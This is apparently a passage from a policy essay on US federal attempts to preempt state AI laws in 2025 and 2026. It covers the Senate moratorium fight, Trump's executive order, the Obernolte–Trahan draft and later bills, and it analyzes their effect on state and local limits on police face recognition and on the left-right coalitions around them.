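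The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing their laws but let them keep those laws on the books and pass new ones. In *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote that few states would bother to pass laws they could not enforce. Police could still have chosen to obey a ban. But residents of Houlton, Maine, got their town's cameras removed by preparing to sue under state law, and under the moratorium the town could have argued that state courts had no power to hear the case.

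The House text had no explicit exception for governments' own use of AI. But lawmakers had added the phrase "entered into interstate commerce" during negotiations, and analysts disagreed about how much government use the phrase excluded.

Haykel (2025) wrote *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that opposed the moratorium. The paper rated the risk that the moratorium would void individual state laws. Haykel thought it unlikely to void a 2024 New Hampshire law on state agencies' use of AI, because an agency's own use is not interstate commerce. He thought it might void Maine's face recognition law, because that law forbids agreements with outside companies, which involves commerce, and because face recognition overlaps so heavily with AI that a court might see the law as regulating AI alone.

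Cantwell distinguished between AI that a state develops itself and commercial AI that it buys. In her reading, the moratorium would have blocked laws on commercial AI, including some that limit police face recognition. Her list of laws that would be blocked included the same New Hampshire law, which bars state agencies from using real-time biometric surveillance in public without a warrant.

MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back* lists laws regulating face recognition among those the moratorium would likely block, and laws guiding state agencies' use of AI among those likely to survive. A law like Maine's, which regulates state agencies' use of face recognition, fits both categories.

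Cantwell's reading best fits how police obtain the software. Detroit bought its system from a company in South Carolina, and Clearview AI sells to departments across the country. A city could have argued that it was only deciding what to buy as a customer, not regulating a market. Courts would have needed years to settle the question, and meanwhile a police chief's lawyers could have advised him that the ban was unenforceable.

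One of the moratorium's exceptions covered any provision whose violation "carries a criminal penalty". Virginia had replaced its ban with a law whose main limit is a list of 14 allowed purposes for searches. An officer who searches for any other purpose commits a misdemeanor, so the state could have kept enforcing the list. The moratorium could still have blocked much stricter bans elsewhere, such as Boston's, which punishes violations only with workplace discipline.

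Another exception protected requirements in generally applicable laws that treated AI and comparable technology alike. Haykel noted that a court might apply this exception to face recognition laws, since they cover the technology whether or not it uses AI. That argument seems weak now that face recognition software depends on machine learning. A surveillance approval ordinance was more likely to qualify, because it also applies to drones and ordinary cameras. Even such an ordinance might not have qualified, because the text joined its conditions with "and", so read literally it protected a general law only if the law's main purpose was also to help AI spread.

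Portland, Oregon's ban on face recognition in shops and hotels was probably the most exposed law. It regulates private companies and lets people sue them for damages. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) opens by asking what the moratorium would have done to that ban. Hung argues that the moratorium strained the constitutional limits on federal power because it would have blocked state rules without replacing them with federal ones. His argument is especially strong for police use, since Congress comes close to running a city's police department if it stops the city from forbidding its own officers to use a product.

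#### How the Senate removed it

In June, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, revised the moratorium so that states would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws to receive money from a $42 billion broadband program. He later limited the penalty to $500 million in new funds, though Democrats argued that the wording still threatened the full amount. A state could have kept its limits on police use of face recognition by giving up the money. The Democrats' bill for a federal face recognition moratorium would similarly use police grants to push states toward bans.

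Opponents of the moratorium included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, and legislators from all 50 states, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*. The Associated Press described a "relentless campaign" by conservative lawmakers, think tanks and social groups. Mike Davis, a conservative activist, went on Steve Bannon's podcast and urged listeners to call their senators about what he called "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists".

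Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have shortened the pause to five years and exempted some laws on child safety and other subjects. It would still have barred states from enforcing rules that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and an outright ban on police use of face recognition might well have counted as such a burden. Blackburn then abandoned the deal, citing problems with its language, and joined Cantwell and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, in sponsoring an amendment to delete the whole provision. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1, in a vote that EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) puts at about 4:30 a.m. on July 1.

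That count greatly overstates the opposition. Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once he had lost, and the only no vote came from Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the entire budget bill, according to PBS News' *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. A handful of Republicans decided the outcome by joining a united Democratic minority. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reports that they argued the moratorium would spread deepfakes, endanger jobs and infringe on states' rights.

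The House vote was just as poor a measure of support for the moratorium. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the budget bill in May and later said she had not known it contained the moratorium. After the Senate vote she wrote, "Federalism is preserved and humans are safe for now."

### The December 2025 executive order

In November 2025, 36 attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress to oppose another proposed ban on state AI laws, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Congress did not pass the ban, and on December 11 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025).

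A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the order puts pressure on states in other ways. It tells the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court, for example by arguing that they regulate interstate commerce. The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list lose access to part of their broadband money, and every federal agency must consider whether it can withhold discretionary grants from those states unless they agree not to enforce the listed laws.

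The order also directs two White House advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would override conflicting state laws. The bill must not override lawful state rules on child safety, data centers or "State government procurement and use of AI".

The exemption for government use covers most state laws on police face recognition, but it has two gaps. It applies only to the draft law, so it does not restrain the task force or the agencies that award grants. It also mentions only state governments, although most American police work for cities and counties. Congress might have read "state governments" to include cities, since states legally create them. The House text of May had avoided this doubt by naming political subdivisions.

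Limits on police use of face recognition were an unlikely target. The order's examples are a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination and laws that require models to alter truthful outputs or companies to disclose information. A lawsuit against Montana's warrant rule would have to claim that a state burdens interstate commerce by requiring its own police to get a warrant. Portland's ban on private use was more vulnerable because no exemption covered it.

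Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who co-chaired a bipartisan House task force on AI, called the order unconstitutional. "An executive order cannot create law and cannot preempt state authority," he said in a statement quoted by Government Technology.

### The June 2026 draft

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Republicans Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana and Democrats Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia and Scott Peters of California joined them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

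Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) would have replaced state rules with federal ones. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue that build the most advanced models would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and hire licensed auditors. In return, the draft would have barred states and cities from having any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model".

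The draft defines development as what a developer does before making a model available, such as training it and deciding whether it is safe to release. It expressly preserves state and local laws on the "implementation, deployment, distribution, offering, or use" of AI. Bans on police use, warrant rules and sole-basis rules would have survived because they govern use. So would Portland's ban on private use and Virginia's accuracy standard, which limits what software police may use rather than what companies may build. A state law forbidding police to give mugshots to a company for training its software would be a harder case, since training is part of development.

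The override and the audit requirement would both have ended after three years unless Congress renewed them. Supporters of the override would therefore have had to seek renewal, as supporters of a ban had to under California's sunset clause.

Insurance Journal (2026) reports that technology firms praised the draft and consumer groups criticized it. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose any ban on state AI legislation. Its president, former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, said the bill would turn the current floor on state legislation into "a federal ceiling". A House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". On the right, Chip Roy of Texas called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026),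 which also reported opposition from industry and labor groups.

### The case for one national standard

Supporters of a national standard have a serious argument that differing state laws are harder on small companies. More than 1,000 AI bills appeared in the first five months of 2025, most of them in the states, according to R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*. Start-ups may not be able to hire lawyers to follow fifty sets of rules, as large companies can. Haykel, whose group opposed the moratorium, agreed that uniform rules could lower costs for small firms, reduce legal uncertainty and help American companies compete abroad.

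In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), Obernolte and Trahan argued that a national framework would better protect the public. They wrote that companies build the most advanced systems in one state and sell them in all 50, and that "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough". They also argued that a law written by both parties would be more likely to survive a change of government.

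The argument is most persuasive for developing large models. A company trains a model once, at great expense, and cannot easily train a separate version for each state. If California requires certain tests before release, the model sold in Texas has passed them too, although Texans had no vote on the rule. A federal rule would at least give voters in every state a say.

The case for overriding state laws is much weaker for police use of face recognition. Few limits on police use affect the product itself, so a company can sell the same software to Fairfax County and not to Boston. Police departments have also always worked under different state laws.

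Uniform rules could still solve a problem for civil libertarians. Austin's ban failed partly because officers could turn to police in Leander. A federal rule that barred companies such as Clearview from running searches for police without a warrant would apply in both cities. It would only need to be a floor, so Boston could keep its stricter ban. The sponsors of the June draft needed a ceiling because companies facing new federal duties wanted relief from state ones in exchange, which is an ordinary legislative bargain. Maryland's House tried to include a similar ceiling in the state's 2024 face recognition law, but the state Senate refused.

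### October to December 2026

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk to a court, and would not have required outside evaluators to have a license. It would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite that wording.

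The bill was meant to regulate advanced models, so Anthropic had no obvious reason to address police searches. But a bill's exact wording matters. The 2025 moratorium threatened Maine's face recognition law because of how the moratorium defined an automated decision system, not because anyone in Congress had complained about Maine.

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate advanced AI, and none would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in the AI policy publication Transformer. Trahan sponsored the revised FRONTIER Act, six months after proposing a ceiling on state laws about AI development. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, sponsored the MONITOR Act, which would require federal approval before a company releases an advanced model. The third, the SAFE AI Act, was a discussion draft with one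 Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models.

Between Anthropic's bill and these proposals, voters gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI decided few races outside some local contests and ballot measures. It also found that the AI industry's campaign groups did badly, while groups favoring safety rules did well. Congress is now much less likely to pass a bill that overrides strong state laws. A bill that regulates AI companies still needs Trump's signature, and his own order calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy.

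The election matters less for police face recognition, since the federal moratorium bill got no vote the last time Democrats controlled Congress.

### Who was in both coalitions

The coalition that defeated the moratorium was far larger than any that had formed over police face recognition, and only some of its members had belonged to those earlier coalitions.

| Group | Limits on police face recognition | Federal override of state AI laws |
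|---|---|---|
| ACLU and EPIC | Led many of the campaigns | Opposed |
| Libertarians | Mostly supported limits | Divided |
| Republican governors | Divided: Montana's signed a warrant rule, Massachusetts's blocked one | Seventeen opposed the moratorium |
| State attorneys general | Seldom campaigned for limits | Forty opposed the moratorium |
| Advocates of child safety | Vermont weakened its ban for child abuse cases | Many opposed |
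| Unions | Boston's teachers supported a ban; police unions fought limits | Labor groups opposed |
| AI safety groups | Absent | Opposed |

EPIC, which had urged New Orleans to keep its ban, celebrated the Senate vote and thanked Ed Markey, the Massachusetts Democrat who has led every version of the federal face recognition moratorium. Teachers' unions also belonged to both alliances. The Boston Teachers Union spoke in favor of Boston's ban in 2020, and Cruz included a teachers' union leader among the people he blamed for his defeat.

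Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed overriding state AI laws in late 2025 and removed license plate readers from state highways in 2026. Few other prominent Republicans have done both, though license plate readers identify cars rather than faces.

The moratorium would have taken power from governors and attorneys general, which gave them their own reason to oppose it. An attorney general who wants to sue an AI company needs a state law to sue under. Limits on police face recognition offer no comparable benefit to a state's top law enforcement officials and sometimes take away a tool. Vermont's attorney general, for example, asked for the exception to his state's ban. State officials who defend their own authority against Washington may also override their cities, as Wisconsin's legislature did when it gave Milwaukee's police chief control of department policy.

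Concern for children led Vermont to add an exception for child abuse cases to its face recognition ban, but in Congress it helped preserve state AI regulation. Blackburn warned that a moratorium would undermine state laws protecting children online. An advocate for abused children could consistently support both Vermont's exception and those state laws, so a group's opposition to the moratorium does not predict whether it would support restricting police face recognition searches.

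AI safety groups, which worry mainly about catastrophic risks from advanced systems, had no part in the face recognition campaigns. They have the most to lose from a narrow override like the June draft, because they care most about state laws on AI development. A civil libertarian concerned mainly with police surveillance could have accepted that draft without losing any existing limit. The 2025 moratorium was so broad that it gave nearly every group a law to defend, but a narrower override might divide them.

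### Regulating police and regulating companies

Face recognition may be a misleading guide to AI regulation in general. Limits on police searches appeal to small-government conservatives because they reduce the government's power, but rules for AI companies increase it. The alliance between the ACLU and conservative legislators might therefore break up as soon as they turn from regulating police to regulating companies.

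Some evidence supports this objection. The libertarian magazine *Reason* criticized San Francisco's Proposition E but published an article in May 2025 titled *A 10-Year Pause on State AI Laws Is the Smart Move*. Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican sponsor of Montana's warrant rule for face recognition, also sponsored the state's Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025. The act lets the government restrict people's private use of computing, including AI, only for a compelling reason. The Frontier Institute, which had testified for the warrant rule, also promoted the act. Supporting both laws was consistent, since both restrain the state, but civil libertarians who want strict rules for AI companies could not count on these conservatives.

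Other Republicans have been willing to regulate companies. Haykel lists two laws with Republican lead sponsors: a Utah law that makes some businesses disclose when customers are dealing with AI, and a Texas law that lets people opt out of automated profiling. Cantwell's memo also lists laws passed by Republican-controlled legislatures in Montana and Arizona that impose civil liability for deceptive deepfakes of candidates. So Montana's legislature was willing both to protect private computing and to regulate one harmful use of it.

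Davis and Bannon distrust large technology companies at least as much as they distrust the government. Their part of the right played little role in the campaigns against police face recognition, and the libertarians who did take part were divided over the moratorium. Republicans therefore joined both coalitions, but for different reasons, and they were often different people. The two groups agree mainly on federalism, the belief that states should decide for themselves. The Tenth Amendment Center cites that principle to justify restricting face recognition, and Greene cited it when she celebrated the Senate vote.

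The 99 senators who voted to remove the moratorium agreed that states should decide how to regulate AI, but they did not have to agree on which rules states should adopt. They did not have to choose, for example, between Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which Trump's order attacks, and Utah's disclosure rule. When members of Congress wrote rules for AI developers, Republican support shrank to three sponsors for the June draft, which included an override of state laws, and one for the SAFE AI Act, which did not.

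The objection therefore gives strong reason to doubt that cooperation between left and right on police surveillance will lead them to pass broad rules for AI companies together. It gives less reason to doubt that they can block an override, since they did so in 2025 despite disagreeing about what the states should do with the power they kept. Republicans also faced different political risks in the two cases, because voting for a ban on police face recognition can mean opposing the local sheriff, while voting against the moratorium mostly meant opposing technology companies, with Republican governors on their side.
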